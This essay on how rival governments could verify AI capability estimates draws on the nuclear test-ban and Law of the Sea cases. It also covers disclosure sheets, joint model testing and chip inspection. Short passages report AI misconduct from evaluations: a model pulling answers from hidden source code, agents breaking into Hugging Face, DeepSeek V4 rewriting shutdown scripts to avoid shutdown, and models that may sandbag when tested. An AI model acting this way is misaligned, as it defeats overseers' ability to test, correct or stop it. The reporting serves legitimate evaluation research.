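The treaty's negotiators had foreseen the problem with geology. Its original protocol required each country to give the other the yields of two tests from each distinct testing area, which would have let the other calibrate its formula. But the countries would exchange this data only after ratification, and senators held back partly because they doubted that anyone could measure Soviet tests accurately, a doubt the data could have reduced. The Office of Technology Assessment noted that the protocol also gave neither side a way to check the yields it received, and that many experts therefore questioned their value.

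The Joint Verification Experiment of 1988 avoided both difficulties. The two governments agreed to hold one test in Nevada, on 17 August, and one near Semipalatinsk, on 14 September, with each side's scientists taking measurements at the other's site. The experiment was meant to make it easier to agree on verification measures for the 1974 treaty, according to a White House statement from the time (Reagan Library, 1988). The two sides agreed that each explosion would be between 100 and 150 kilotons.

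The Americans favoured an on-site method called CORRTEX. Engineers drill a second hole about ten metres from the bomb and lower an electrical cable into it. The shock wave crushes the cable from the bottom up, and the speed at which the cable shortens indicates the yield. This method also has hidden assumptions, about the properties of the surrounding rock and the distance between the bomb and the cable. If the engineers misjudge that distance by one metre, the estimate for a test of about 150 kilotons can be off by 50 kilotons.

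In Nevada, CORRTEX reportedly put the yield at 155 to 163 kilotons, over the treaty limit. The Soviet news agency TASS reported that an American instrument had registered an American "violation", while distant Soviet seismic stations showed 140 kilotons, using the kind of method Washington had dismissed. The State Department said the test was within the limit, although American officials had not given Soviet tests the same benefit of the doubt. The State Department was probably right. If the true yield was 140 kilotons, both CORRTEX readings were well inside the method's stated margin of 30%.

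At the Soviet site, the two on-site measurements were close, at 115 kilotons by the American measurement and 122 by the Soviet one. *Yields of Underground Nuclear Explosions at Azgir and Shagan River, USSR* (Sykes, 1991) cites a newspaper report for these figures because the official results were still classified. The measurements gave seismologists an explosion on Soviet soil whose size both countries had measured directly.

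Sykes also showed how to check yields that the other side has disclosed. Soviet scientists had published the yields of several older tests in 1989. Sykes first derived a formula for the Soviet site using only explosions elsewhere, then found that the Soviet figures fit it very closely. Adding those figures to his data hardly changed the formula, which became mb = 4.48 + 0.79 log₁₀(*Y*) and puts a magnitude of 6.2 at almost exactly 150 kilotons. He had recalculated the magnitudes for individual tests, so the match with the older reading of 6.2 may be partly luck. He also found that the largest explosion at the site, of 193 kilotons, took place in 1973, before the limit existed.

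The experiment showed that the two countries could measure each other's tests accurately enough, and it led to new verification rules that combined seismic and on-site measurement. The Senate unanimously consented to ratification in September 1990, and ratification followed on 11 December, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. The experiment didn't formally settle the old accusations. In February 1990 the Bush administration dropped the phrase "likely violation" but still said that past evidence suggested some tests had exceeded the limit.

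Participants also valued the experiment for other reasons. Viktor Mikhailov, who led the Soviet technical team in Nevada, thought the main result was personal contact with American nuclear physicists, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment*.

van der Vink and Paine argue that accuracy was never the main obstacle. In their view, the Reagan and Bush administrations wanted to keep testing and used the uncertainty to put off a complete ban. CORRTEX suited that aim because it works only when the tester announces an explosion in advance, so it is useless for catching secret tests. A former Pentagon official, Frank Gaffney, wrote in 1988 that some people in government regarded this limitation as a virtue. His account supports their reading of the motives, though it doesn't show that everyone who doubted the seismic estimates was insincere.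 A negotiator can use an honest technical question to delay an agreement that he opposes for other reasons.

### The mining model at the Law of the Sea talks

In the 1970s, delegates to a United Nations conference on the law of the sea had to decide what mining companies should pay an international authority for taking metals from the deep seabed. They disagreed about how much profit a typical mine would make. Nobody had run such a mine commercially, so delegates couldn't use experience to check claims that a fee was ruinous or trivial. The profit estimates depended on hidden assumptions about the costs of building and running a mine and the future prices of the metals.

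A model from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) gave them a common way to work through those assumptions. Its inputs were technical and economic figures, such as costs and prices, and the terms of a proposed deal, such as fees and profit shares. From these it calculated what a mine would earn and how much would go to the authority. Tommy Koh of Singapore, who led the group on finance, reported that its experts were "immediately confronted with the need to agree on a set of assumptions". The blog Still More Complicated (2011) quotes his report from a book by James Sebenius, a negotiation scholar, who thought the model's effect on the talks was hard to overestimate.

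An invented example shows what delegates could learn from such a model. A mine sells $260 million of metal a year and costs $110 million a year to run. One proposal would charge the mine a fixed $30 million a year, and another would charge it 20% of its yearly surplus.

| Metal prices | Surplus before payment | Fixed fee | 20% share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% lower than expected | $72 million | $30 million | $14 million |
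| As expected | $150 million | $30 million | $30 million |
| 30% higher than expected | $228 million | $30 million | $46 million |

The two proposals are worth the same at the expected prices, but a delegate who expects high prices would prefer the share, and so would a mining company that fears low ones. They can agree on the share without settling their dispute about prices, and in this case the dispute makes agreement easier. Braeuninger and Koenig (2000) note that Sebenius considered such differences in probability assessment, as well as attitudes to risk, when studying the financial terms.

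It isn't obvious why developing countries would trust a model from an American university when American companies hoped to do the mining. *The computer as mediator* (Sebenius, 1982) studied four negotiations that used models and concluded that models can help when they appear independent and credible. One benefit Sebenius describes is that delegates can save face by leaving an entrenched position because of a calculation, without conceding anything to an opponent. It probably also helped that the model described a generic mine, which let delegates argue about costs without revealing any company's figures, and that anyone who disliked an input could ask what would happen if it changed.

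The agreed inputs could still be wrong. A shared assumption about the price of nickel lets delegates compare proposals on the same basis, but it doesn't make the price easier to predict. As late as 2000, Braeuninger and Koenig expected mines on land to produce more than the seabed in the near future.

The model had a more serious limit, which Sebenius also identified. Its kind of rationality may be irrelevant where the parties' basic values or ideologies clash. The delegates agreed on detailed financial terms for mining, but according to the description of Sebenius's book *Negotiating the Law of the Sea*, the United States then abruptly rejected the results of the negotiations. Kikugawa (2009) follows the process from the 1980 draft treaty through the American rejection to a further agreement in 1994, which set aside most of the detailed financial terms the model had helped to produce. The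 delegates had solved the problem of estimating a mine's profits, but some American objections were about who should control the seabed.

### How far the cases apply to AI

The troop counts suggest that negotiators should agree on counting rules before they compare totals. An unreleased AI model is a little like a tank in storage, in that it exists but isn't in use, so each side can honestly include or exclude it. The Vienna talks also suggest that the parties may not need to agree on a starting estimate if they can inspect whatever the deal limits. That works better for limits on chips or data centres, which inspectors can count, than for limits on capability.

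The most useful lesson from the test-ban dispute is the distinction between random and systematic error. CAISI's 28-point margin for DeepSeek V4 describes random error, as the "factor of two" did for explosions. The choice of benchmarks is more like the geology, because it can bias an estimate in one direction no matter how often testers repeat the test. Governments could look for such bias by testing the same model with their own methods, which would be easiest with an open-weight model.

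But seismologists were measuring a physical quantity. An explosion releases a definite amount of energy, and a kiloton is the same amount of energy in Nevada and Kazakhstan. Once scientists had a test of known yield, they could find the correction that made the seismic estimate match. AI capability combines many skills and has no agreed unit. No experiment could show that CAISI is correct to give cybersecurity the same weight as mathematics. Two governments could run every test together, get identical scores and still disagree about which model is more capable.

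Fighting power, like AI capability, has no agreed unit. The Warsaw Pact argued that NATO's anti-tank weapons and battle-ready divisions offset the Pact's advantage in tanks. The 1990 Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe left that argument unresolved and limited things that inspectors could count. Negotiators over AI could likewise choose a narrow measure, such as success on a stated set of cyber tasks. But developers can train a model to do well on a known test, whereas no government could change the rock under the Soviet nuclear test site at Semipalatinsk to improve its results.

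The mining model applies most directly to forecasts. Officials from both countries could change the doubling time and other inputs in a shared calculation without revealing anything about their own laboratories. Sebenius's limit would still apply if one government wanted to slow down and the other wanted to win.

Negotiators over AI also have less time to correct an estimate before it goes out of date. The argument about Soviet yields lasted 14 years, but the yields of the disputed explosions did not change, so better science could eventually correct the early estimates. When CAISI measured DeepSeek V4 in April 2026, it estimated the gap between models that laboratories in both countries had surpassed by the autumn.

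## What a usable disclosure contains

The Warsaw Pact's troop total was hard to use in the Vienna talks because it came without the breakdown by unit or base that NATO needed to check it. A bare statement that one country is eight months ahead in AI has the same defect. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) addresses a similar problem in AI regulation. It argues that regulators should make AI developers list the assumptions behind their safety tests, justify each one, and submit the justifications to outside experts. If the justifications were inadequate, development would have to stop.

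The list concerns claims that a model lacks some dangerous ability. A government makes the same kind of claim when it gives a low estimate of its own models' capabilities, so the list is useful in negotiations even though a negotiator can't stop a rival's laboratories by calling their assumptions inadequate.

### Four assumptions behind a low estimate

Testers can't let a model attack a real power grid, so they give it *proxy tasks*, which are safer tasks that stand in for the dangerous one. If the model fails them, the testers conclude that it couldn't do the dangerous task either. Barnett and Thiergart set out what must be true for that conclusion to hold.

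One assumption is that testers have thought of every way the model could cause serious harm. For misuse by people, a developer might justify this assumption by showing that its experts can find any route an attacker could find, though that is harder if the attacker is a well-funded state. It is harder still for AI systems acting on their own, which may notice routes that no human would. A single overlooked route makes the assumption false. For example, a list of threats that covered only human attackers would have missed the break-in at Hugging Face, which AI agents carried out during a safety exercise.

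The proxy tasks also have to be valid. Failure on a proxy is reassuring only if any model that can do the dangerous task can also do the proxy. A model that can't find a flaw in a bank's software, for example, might still be able to rob the bank by tricking an employee into revealing a password. Specialists could justify the proxy by showing that every realistic attack includes the tested step. If a model failed the proxy and then carried out the attack, their justification would be wrong. AI models sometimes find routes that test designers didn't intend. In METR's test, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted the expected answer from hidden source code.

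*Adequate elicitation* means that testers have got the model to perform as well as the people they worry about could. A higher score with a new prompt proves that earlier testing fell short, but repeated low scores don't prove that testing was adequate, because the testers may have kept missing the same trick. For misuse, Barnett and Thiergart suggest giving testers more than attackers will have, such as the ability to retrain the model and a version without safety training. If the model still fails, members of the public with monitored access will probably do no better. Barnett and Thiergart know of no comparable justification when the worry is a model acting on its own, partly because the model might underperform on purpose.

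Elicitation can also make an estimate too high. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from a network of nine countries and the European Union, warns that testers may fit their methods too closely to one test.

Forecasts depend on a further assumption, that there will be enough warning. Developers plan to watch for *precursor capabilities*, weaker abilities that they expect to see before the dangerous ones, and to stop when these appear. Barnett and Thiergart describe the warning as a gap in the computing power used for training, but the same reasoning works in months. The plan is safe only if

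gap ≥ time between tests + time to analyse results + time to respond

If the precursor is a time horizon of 16 hours and the danger begins at 64 hours, the danger is two doublings away. When horizons double every four months, that takes eight months. A laboratory that tests every three months, takes two months to analyse the results and needs two more to add safeguards may take seven months to respond. With METR's doubling time of 89 days, the gap is less than six months and the safeguards may come too late. The switching value, at which the gap is exactly seven months, is a doubling time of three and a half months.

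According to Barnett and Thiergart, nobody can robustly justify this assumption at present, because no method predicts whether there will be a gap or how large it will be. Both capabilities could appear in the same model. In a joint slowdown, the two governments' views on the gap would determine how often they thought inspectors should test.

Barnett and Thiergart set a very demanding standard. They think developers can't currently justify several of the assumptions they rely on, so a regulator who applied the standard strictly would halt much of frontier development. Negotiators could apply it less strictly by marking each assumption on the list as tested, argued for, or simply assumed.

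### A disclosure sheet for the DeepSeek V4 estimate

An estimate used in a negotiation often compares two countries or predicts a date, so it requires more disclosure than a safety test does. The eleven-item sheet below was created for this reference, and no government or standards body has adopted it. It is filled in for CAISI's May 2026 claim that DeepSeek V4 was about 8 months behind the frontier, using what CAISI published with that claim.

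| Item | Disclosed | Left open |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity and cut-off date | Overall capability in April 2026, expressed as months behind the American frontier | When the figure goes out of date |
| Models included | 35 models; the comparison covers public releases only | Exact scores for all but four |
| Benchmarks and weights | Nine tests for V4; equal weight for five domains; a suite chosen before the results came in | Names of the other seven benchmarks in the fit; reasons for the weights; proof of when CAISI chose the suite |
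| Test setup | DeepSeek's recommended settings; agent software; token budgets; type of chip | Whether the American models' safeguards were on; how much of the cyber test V4 took |
| Uncertainty | 28 points either way on V4's score, at 95% confidence | A range for the 8 months |
| Trend fit | Least-squares lines through each country's frontier models | Where the lines start; what counts as a frontier model |
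| Forecast inputs | None, as the claim is not a forecast | Everything needed for a forward-looking lead |
| Deployment lag | None | The lag in either country, for any effect |
| Switching values | None | What change in tests or weights would reverse the result |
| Sponsor | CAISI, a US government centre | Any statement about conflicts of interest |
| What is withheld and why | PortBench is private; fuller accounts of it and of the method are to follow | Task-by-task results; the reason for withholding each item |

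CAISI made no claim about forecast inputs or deployment lag, so the blanks in those rows aren't failings on its part. But an official who cites the 8 months to argue that China will have or deploy today's American capabilities by a certain date has to fill in those rows.

The test setup row has a weakness that is easy to miss. CAISI tested V4 on only some of the tasks in the cyber benchmark, which carries a fifth of the weight. It estimated V4's score of 32% from that subset, using the same statistical method that produces the overall scores. CAISI discloses this in a footnote to the results table, but doesn't say how large the subset was or why it didn't run the full benchmark.

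The missing switching value can be estimated from the published percentages. Suppose that the three tests absent from DeepSeek's own report share one part of the weight equally, and the other six tests share the rest. V4 then matches Claude Opus 4.6 only if the three tests together get about 4% of the weight or less, whereas CAISI gave them half. Someone who thinks CAISI overweighted these tests would have to give them almost no weight to conclude that V4 matched a two-month-old American model. This supports CAISI's ranking more strongly than its margin of error does, and CAISI could report it in one line.

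Such a switching value is also safe to disclose. The weighting at which one model overtakes another doesn't reveal to a rival what a government would accept, whereas the lead at which the government would sign an agreement does.

The sponsor row matters more in a negotiation than in a scientific paper. CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which belongs to the Commerce Department, the department that restricts chip exports to China. This doesn't show that anyone adjusted the results, but *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a guide from the Canadian government department ISED, recommends that evaluators disclose potential conflicts of interest so that readers can decide whether they need independent tests.

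CAISI's report on GLM-5.2, ten weeks later, filled several of the gaps. CAISI defined a frontier model, said where the trend lines start, added a confidence band around them, and explained which safeguards were on. It also said that it ran downloaded copies of the Chinese models on its own servers, and that the developers' online services might give different results. But unlike the V4 page, the report doesn't state how CAISI weighted the benchmarks. A fixed sheet would make such an omission obvious by leaving a row empty.

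### Whether existing standards cover forecasts and deployment

Several bodies have written rules or advice on reporting AI tests. In January 2026, CAISI's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced a draft of NIST's guidance, AI 800-2. Public comments closed in March, and NAAIMES was still citing the draft in July. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposed a standard for how AI companies report tests of chemical and biological capabilities. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the AI Act. The European Commission could begin enforcing the Act's rules on general-purpose models from 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

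| Document | What it applies to | Forecasts? | Lag between capability and effect? |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST AI 800-2, draft | Automated benchmark tests | No | No |
| NAAIMES guide | Automated tests, mostly of capabilities | No | No |
| STREAM, version 1 | Chemical and biological benchmarks | Yes, some months ahead | No |
| EU code, safety and security chapter | Models that pose systemic risks | Yes, for the next risk tier | No |

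NIST's draft covers reporting in a section on analysing and presenting results. But The Box Commons' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026) noted that the draft gives no guidance on when to test again, and an estimate of a lead can go out of date within months.

The NAAIMES guide doesn't cover the interpretation of results, the stage at which a test score becomes a lead. It also leaves out tests in which a model works as an agent, though it says that many of its practices apply to them. PortBench and the cyber test, two of the three benchmarks that produced most of V4's gap, were agent tests. China doesn't belong to the network, so Chinese officials may see the network's advice as the other side's rules.

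STREAM (McCaslin et al.) is the most detailed of the four on forecasts. It asks companies to predict how a model's performance might improve over the next three to six months as people find better ways to use it. If the company will publish the model's parameters, the prediction has to extend 12 to 24 months ahead. To earn full marks, a company also has to estimate when one of its models might reach the next important threshold.

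STREAM also comes close to requiring switching values. A company has to say what evidence would have changed its conclusion, and whether it registered that interpretation before running the tests. In one of the invented examples, the company says in advance that a score below 60% would be strong evidence that the model lacks expert laboratory skills, and that a higher score would call for further tests. STREAM also calls for companies to report disagreements among the staff who judged the results. If CAISI's analysts had argued over the equal weights, a negotiator would learn more from a summary of that argument than from more precise scores.

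Under the EU code, developers disclose something similar in two documents. In a model report, which goes to the EU's AI Office, the developer justifies its decision to accept the model's risks and describes foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. In a separate safety framework, the developer estimates when it expects to have a model beyond the highest risk tier its models have reached so far, and gives the assumptions and uncertainties behind the estimate. The second duty is the closest of any to what a pacing negotiation needs, because it covers both a date and its inputs. However, a foreign government won't normally see either document in full, because the public version need only be a summary.

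None of the four covers how long a capability takes to have a stated economic or military effect. The EU code covers assumptions about how people will use a model and build it into other systems, but not when the effects will occur. STREAM uses "deployment" to mean a model's release, and covers how long the safety team had to consider the results before release. Negotiators who want to disclose deployment lags will have to write their own rules.

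### Reporting many analyses instead of one

Even a complete sheet describes only one way of analysing the data. Silberzahn and colleagues tested how much the choice of analysis can matter in *Many Analysts, One Data Set* (2018). They gave 29 research teams the same records of red cards in professional football, covering about 2,000 players, and asked whether referees were more likely to send off players with dark skin than players with light skin. Each team chose its own statistical method and which other factors to allow for, such as a player's position.

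The teams' estimates ranged from 11% lower odds of a red card for dark-skinned players to almost three times the odds, with a median of 31% higher odds. Twenty teams found a statistically significant effect and nine did not. The analysts' expertise, their prior beliefs and their ratings of each other's methods explained little of the spread. A reader of any single team's paper would have seen one estimate and its margin of error, but not how far the other teams' estimates were from it.

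The next table applies the same method to V4's results on a small scale. It compares V4 with Opus 4.6, using the percentages CAISI published and seven ways of choosing and weighting the tests. A result near zero means V4 matched Opus 4.6, a model about two months old, and a negative result means it was further behind.

| Tests and weights | V4 minus Opus 4.6, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Science and mathematics only | +1.6 |
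| Public benchmarks, equal weight per domain | −4.0 |
| All nine benchmarks, equal weight each | −4.8 |
| Without abstract reasoning, equal weight per domain | −5.3 |
| All five domains, equal weight (CAISI's choice) | −7.7 |
| Cyber only | −14.0 |
| The two non-public benchmarks only | −16.5 |

V4 was behind Opus 4.6 in six of the seven analyses, so that conclusion doesn't depend on CAISI's weights, although the size of the gap does. CAISI's weights give a gap near the middle of the range. The six-out-of-seven count isn't a probability, because adding ten more versions of the science and mathematics comparison could change it without providing new information. Averages in percentage points also understate gaps on easy tests, and they don't convert to months.

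The Chinese and American governments could run a larger exercise on an open-weight model. Each would nominate several teams, and every team would receive the same task-by-task results and calculate the lead in the way it thought best. If the two countries' estimates overlapped, the governments would have a range that neither had chosen. If the estimates split by nationality, negotiators could look for the choices that caused the split. CAISI would first have to release the task-by-task results, or another tester would have to produce them.

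Silberzahn's teams varied the method but took the question as given. *Sensitivity auditing*, which Andrea Saltelli and colleagues set out in *What do I make of your latinorum?* (2013), also examines the question. The title quotes a character in an Italian novel who suspects a priest of using Latin to confuse him, and Saltelli's team worries that experts use mathematical models in the same way. An auditor varies a model's inputs, as in ordinary sensitivity analysis, but also looks for assumptions the modellers left unstated, checks whether anyone had a reason to exaggerate or play down the uncertainty, and asks whether the model answers the question the decision depends on.

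The dispute over Soviet nuclear tests shows how an audit differs from a sensitivity analysis. A sensitivity analysis would have shown that the estimated yields depended heavily on the correction for geology. Auditors would also have asked why the American panel recommended only about half the correction that its data indicated.

For V4, an auditor might ask why the published figure describes overall capability. If the negotiators are discussing an incident channel for cyberattacks, olympiad mathematics scores matter little, and an estimate of the lead in cyber capability alone would be more useful. The auditor would also notice that the 28-point margin makes the result look more certain than the choice of tests justifies. Chinese and American auditors might judge these points differently, so each side would do better to audit the other's estimate than its own.

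### Objections to disclosure sheets

A long list can hide the assumption that matters most. STREAM has 28 criteria, and a busy official won't weigh each of them. The V4 page names the types of chip that CAISI used to run the model but gives no range for the 8-month lead. One remedy is to order the sheet by how much each item could change the result. For V4, the choice of tests would come first, since it moves the lead by about six months, and the margin of error in the score would come much lower, since it moves the lead by less than one month. Items whose effect nobody has calculated should go in a separate group, because putting them last would suggest that they are harmless.

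This still helps only with assumptions somebody has thought of. Barnett and Thiergart call their list incomplete. A rival's analysts have a strong motive to find what is missing, which is a reason to show them the sheet before the talks.

Disclosure can also make an estimate look more exact than it is. ISED recommends confidence intervals and gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly. The 95% interval runs from 74% to 89%, so a second model with 87 correct answers may be no better. But the interval covers only what would happen with other questions of the same kind, so it doesn't account for the possibility that these are the wrong questions. The interval itself may also be wrong. NIST researchers warned in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026) that some common ways of calculating benchmark results produce invalid uncertainty estimates.

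The sheet should therefore allow entries in words, including "unknown". The evidence doesn't support any single number for China's deployment lag, so a party could enter "unknown" and show what follows from lags of 24 and 48 months. STREAM likewise accepts forecasts in words.

The most serious objection is that parties will disclose only what helps them. A sheet agreed before the tests makes this harder, since the other side can see a blank row and ask about it. Several of STREAM's rules work this way. For example, a company that didn't try other test conditions has to say so. If details are too sensitive to publish, McCaslin and colleagues let the company show them to an independent body, such as an AI safety institute, which then makes a public statement about them. ISED similarly distinguishes what evaluators can tell the public, trusted bodies such as governments, and the model's developer.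 Washington and Beijing would first need a body that both trust, but existing institutes belong to one government or another.

A party can still choose which estimate to disclose. A government with six sets of results might submit a flawless sheet for the most convenient one. To prevent this, the parties would have to agree on the quantity, the models and the tests before anyone had seen the results, and each would have to list every test it had run.

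A complete sheet can also describe a bad test. STREAM grades only the quality of reporting, so a company can earn full marks by fully describing a badly flawed evaluation. McCaslin and colleagues mention Volkswagen, which programmed its diesel cars to pollute less when they detected an official emissions test. A full and accurate description of the test setup would not have helped a regulator, and it would not help a government whose rival had trained a model to underperform when tested.

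## Checking estimates and writing terms that adjust to results

A government that receives a complete disclosure sheet still has to decide whether to believe it. It can independently check some kinds of claims more thoroughly than others.

| Claim | What the checker gets | What comes out | What can stay hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| This open-weight model scores 46% | The parameters and, for a public benchmark, the tasks | A score that others can reproduce | Stronger models the developer hasn't published |
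| Our closed model scores 70% | Supervised use of the model, sometimes with code and training data | A score and a report, often with parts removed | Other models; whether the tested version is the one in use |
| No training run here exceeded the limit | Access to data centres, chip records or monitoring devices | A chip count, or a finding that no large run took place | Undeclared sites; what the permitted runs achieved |
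| A model will do this by 2028 | A dated forecast and a rule for judging it | A forecasting score, once the date has passed | Other forecasts that the party made and didn't register |

Any test can also give a misleadingly low score if a developer has trained the model to hold back, or if the model does so unprompted.

Open-weight models are the easiest to check, but only after the developer publishes the weights. UK AISI and CAISI released their assessment of Kimi K3 up to four days before Moonshot published its weights, so they relied on Moonshot to host the model for testing.

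For closed models, the checker sees only what the developer agrees to show. OpenAI has signed agreements with four outside evaluators, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Depending on the task, the evaluators get saved versions of models from different points in training, source code, training data and conversations with staff. METR will study OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Apollo Research will look for signs that models covertly work against their developer. This access provides much more information than a benchmark score, but a foreign government still receives only what the evaluators publish. Deep access also creates risks, such as leaks. RUSI (2026), a British defence think tank, held workshops that produced an "Access–Risk Matrix" for closed models and ways to reduce the risks.

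### Two testing arrangements in use

The British and American institutes agreed in 2024 to test advanced models jointly and to share research, staff and access to models, according to UK AISI's *Announcing the UK and US AISI partnership*. Both are government bodies, so neither depends on developers for income. Developers give them some closed models before release, sometimes with the safeguards off. ITPro's *Microsoft joins competitors in handing over AI models for advanced testing* reports that Microsoft has agreed to testing by both.

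These agreements are voluntary and guarantee little, as Britain found in September 2026. Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 without letting the British institute test it first, and the institute's director told a parliamentary committee that no organisation outside the United States had access. Later that month the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from British testers until American officials had reviewed them, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. Washington had withdrawn the request by 11 October, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), which cited the Telegraph. The British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, then confirmed that the institute was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but said that a country reliant on "someone else's technology" has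 to be clear-eyed about how permanent any outcome is (The Indian Express, *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*). If a close ally can lose access to a model this easily, a Chinese tester would need a much firmer right than a voluntary agreement provides.

Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) describes a different arrangement. DeepSeek commissioned Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety, to test a newer version of V4. They agreed the fee in advance, and it did not depend on the results. DeepSeek had no part in designing or interpreting the tests and could not revise or veto the findings. Concordia had "black-box" access, meaning it sent prompts to DeepSeek's online service and read the answers.

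Concordia found the model's dangerous capabilities below those of the best closed and the best open-weight models in all five areas it tested, including cyberattacks and loss of control. CAISI, an American government centre, had also placed the April version behind the frontier. It therefore roughly agrees with Concordia, a Chinese contractor, although the two used different tests on different versions. These findings are less reassuring than they seem, because a developer worried about regulators may welcome the conclusion that its model isn't especially dangerous.

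Concordia published results that DeepSeek would probably not have chosen to publish, which is better evidence of Concordia's independence. The model rewrote shutdown scripts to avoid being shut down in 40% of relevant cases without guardrails and in 12% with them. Its safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100 when attackers adapted their methods to get round its defences. Concordia also warned that the model often showed signs of knowing it was being tested, including on the shutdown benchmark, so the 40% is not a reliable estimate of the rate in ordinary use.

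The fixed fee removes one reason to shade the findings, but the hope of another contract may still influence a contractor. The British and American government institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, don't have that problem, though their governments have a stake in the result. They have sometimes had more access than Concordia did, but they can lose it. Concordia's publication terms are clearer than those of the two institutes, which did not name the American models they compared with Kimi K3.

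Neither arrangement would satisfy both sides in a negotiation. CAISI and Concordia could improve on them by testing the same open-weight model and exchanging their records. Running downloaded copies would be better, because a developer that hosts the model could in principle serve testers a different version.

### How much testers differ

Even friendly institutes that test the same model get different scores. *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, by the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, gives the results from late 2024, when the American, British and Singaporean institutes ran Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 405B on the same public benchmarks.

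| Benchmark | Singapore | UK | US |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics), before corrections | 89.9 | 94.8 | 96.4 |
| GSM8K, after corrections | 96.2 | 94.8 | 96.4 |
| SQuAD2.0 (reading comprehension) | 77.5 | 73.3 | 82.7 |

On the mathematics test, the teams shared their code and records and found that they had set different limits on answer length and used different software to pick out the final answer. After they fixed these differences, the widest gap fell from 6.5 points to 1.6.

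Nobody made a mistake on the reading test, but the scores still differed by 9.4 points. The American team had improved its instructions and let the model reason step by step, while the others gave it basic instructions. The teams can trace a gap like this by sharing code, but they still have to decide which conditions they care about. DeepSeek V4 trailed Claude Opus 4.6 by an average of 4.8 points on CAISI's nine benchmarks. The tests aren't the same, but the comparison shows that a difference between two careful testers can be as large as a difference between two countries' models.

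Tests of agents add more ways to disagree. In the network's third exercise, described in UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, AI models judged whether other models had acted safely. One judge disagreed with human reviewers in about 23% of cases and the other in about 28%, and for most languages the AI judges were more lenient. In the hacking tests, agents ran into faults in the testing software on 13 to 40% of the tasks they failed. The tasks were still solvable, but some of those failures may reflect the software more than the model. But doubling the token limit from 2.5 million to 5 million made almost no difference, so negotiators don't need to argue over every setting.

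The network, now called NAAIMES, recommends that testers always score answers in the same way but allows them to prompt models differently when they want to find each model's best performance. Testers should then record every change and its effect on the result. A joint American and Chinese exercise could follow the same rule. Neither side would have to reveal any secrets if they began with an open-weight model and old public tests, as the network did.

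### Inspecting chips and data centres

Much of the research on verification is about computing facilities, because inspectors can count chips. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report from Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative, Harack, Trager and colleagues deliberately chose assumptions that make verification hard. They assumed that developers could spread training over many small data centres with little loss, that better algorithms might rapidly increase what a given number of chips can do, that armies and intelligence agencies would use AI for secret work, and that future treaties might have to regulate that work too.

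On these assumptions, states could already verify an agreement to pool resources for a common project. They couldn't yet verify rules about what data centres compute, but Harack and colleagues think this would be possible after about five years of serious effort. One scheme requires special monitoring devices in data centres, plus a separate data centre that both sides have inspected and trust to run private computations. Even after five years, Harack and colleagues expect only limited verification of AI-enabled weapons, partly because weapons are mobile and no army wants a rival to inspect them.

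*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), explains the steps in more detail. Inspectors first have to know where the chips are. They can visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras. This requires no new technology, but each country has to let them in. Alternatively, how quickly a chip answers servers around the world can show roughly where it is. This fails if someone extracts the chip's secret key and uses it to answer from elsewhere.

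The next step is to show that the chips aren't training a prohibited model. Suppose a data centre with 10,000 chips, which has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month, has records of using 6.5 million to serve customers. The other 0.7 million are unaccounted for, which is too few for a prohibited run that needs 5 million. But eight such data centres would have 5.6 million unaccounted for in total, enough for the run if it were split across them. This is why Scher and Thiergart worry about distributed training, and why inspectors may have to monitor fairly small sites.

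The records could be false. To check them, inspectors could rerun a sample of the declared work in a data centre that both sides trust, although Scher and Thiergart call building one "a tall order". A simpler method is to restrict how much data can pass between groups of chips. A connection can be fast enough to send text to customers but too slow for distant chips to train one model together.

The two reports agree that most strict verification isn't ready. Scher and Thiergart say most of their mechanisms need years of research, although physical access can often substitute for missing technology. The choice of verification method therefore also depends on a capability forecast. If the AI Futures Project is right that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027, a five-year programme would finish too late, and negotiators would have to rely on visits, cameras and interviews with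 staff. If the forecast were 2035, they would have time to build the better system first.

### Compliance and capability

Most of these proposals would verify compliance with a rule, which means answering a yes-or-no question, such as whether any training run exceeded a limit. Verifying a capability estimate is a different task because it requires finding out what a model can do.

The answers can differ. Suppose a treaty limits the computing power of training runs, and better algorithms double what developers get from each chip every year. After three years, a permitted run could produce a model that would once have needed eight times the limit. Inspectors could truthfully report full compliance every year while both countries' estimates of each other's capabilities became badly outdated. Inspected chip counts help with an estimate, but someone still has to convert them to months of lead,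 as the Institute for Progress did.

Nuclear testing was simpler because the treaty limited the same quantity that seismologists were estimating, so the Joint Verification Experiment could help with both tasks. In AI, only one of Scher and Thiergart's three goals directly concerns capability. It is to let a country prove that a test result is authentic. Special hardware would run only code that both sides had approved, hide each side's secrets from the other, and confirm that the tested model was the one in use. Scher and Thiergart doubt that today's chips could withstand a determined government. They also don't expect hardware to solve the problem that an authentic result can come from a poor test. Harack and colleagues leave model evaluation to an appendix, partly under the heading "Open-ended challenges".

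### Holding forecasts to account

Nobody can verify a forecast on the day an official presents it, but both sides can agree in advance on how to judge it. They need an event, a deadline, a probability and someone to rule on whether the event occurred. A *scoring rule* then turns the probability and the outcome into a number. The best-known is the Brier score:

score = (*p* − *o*)²

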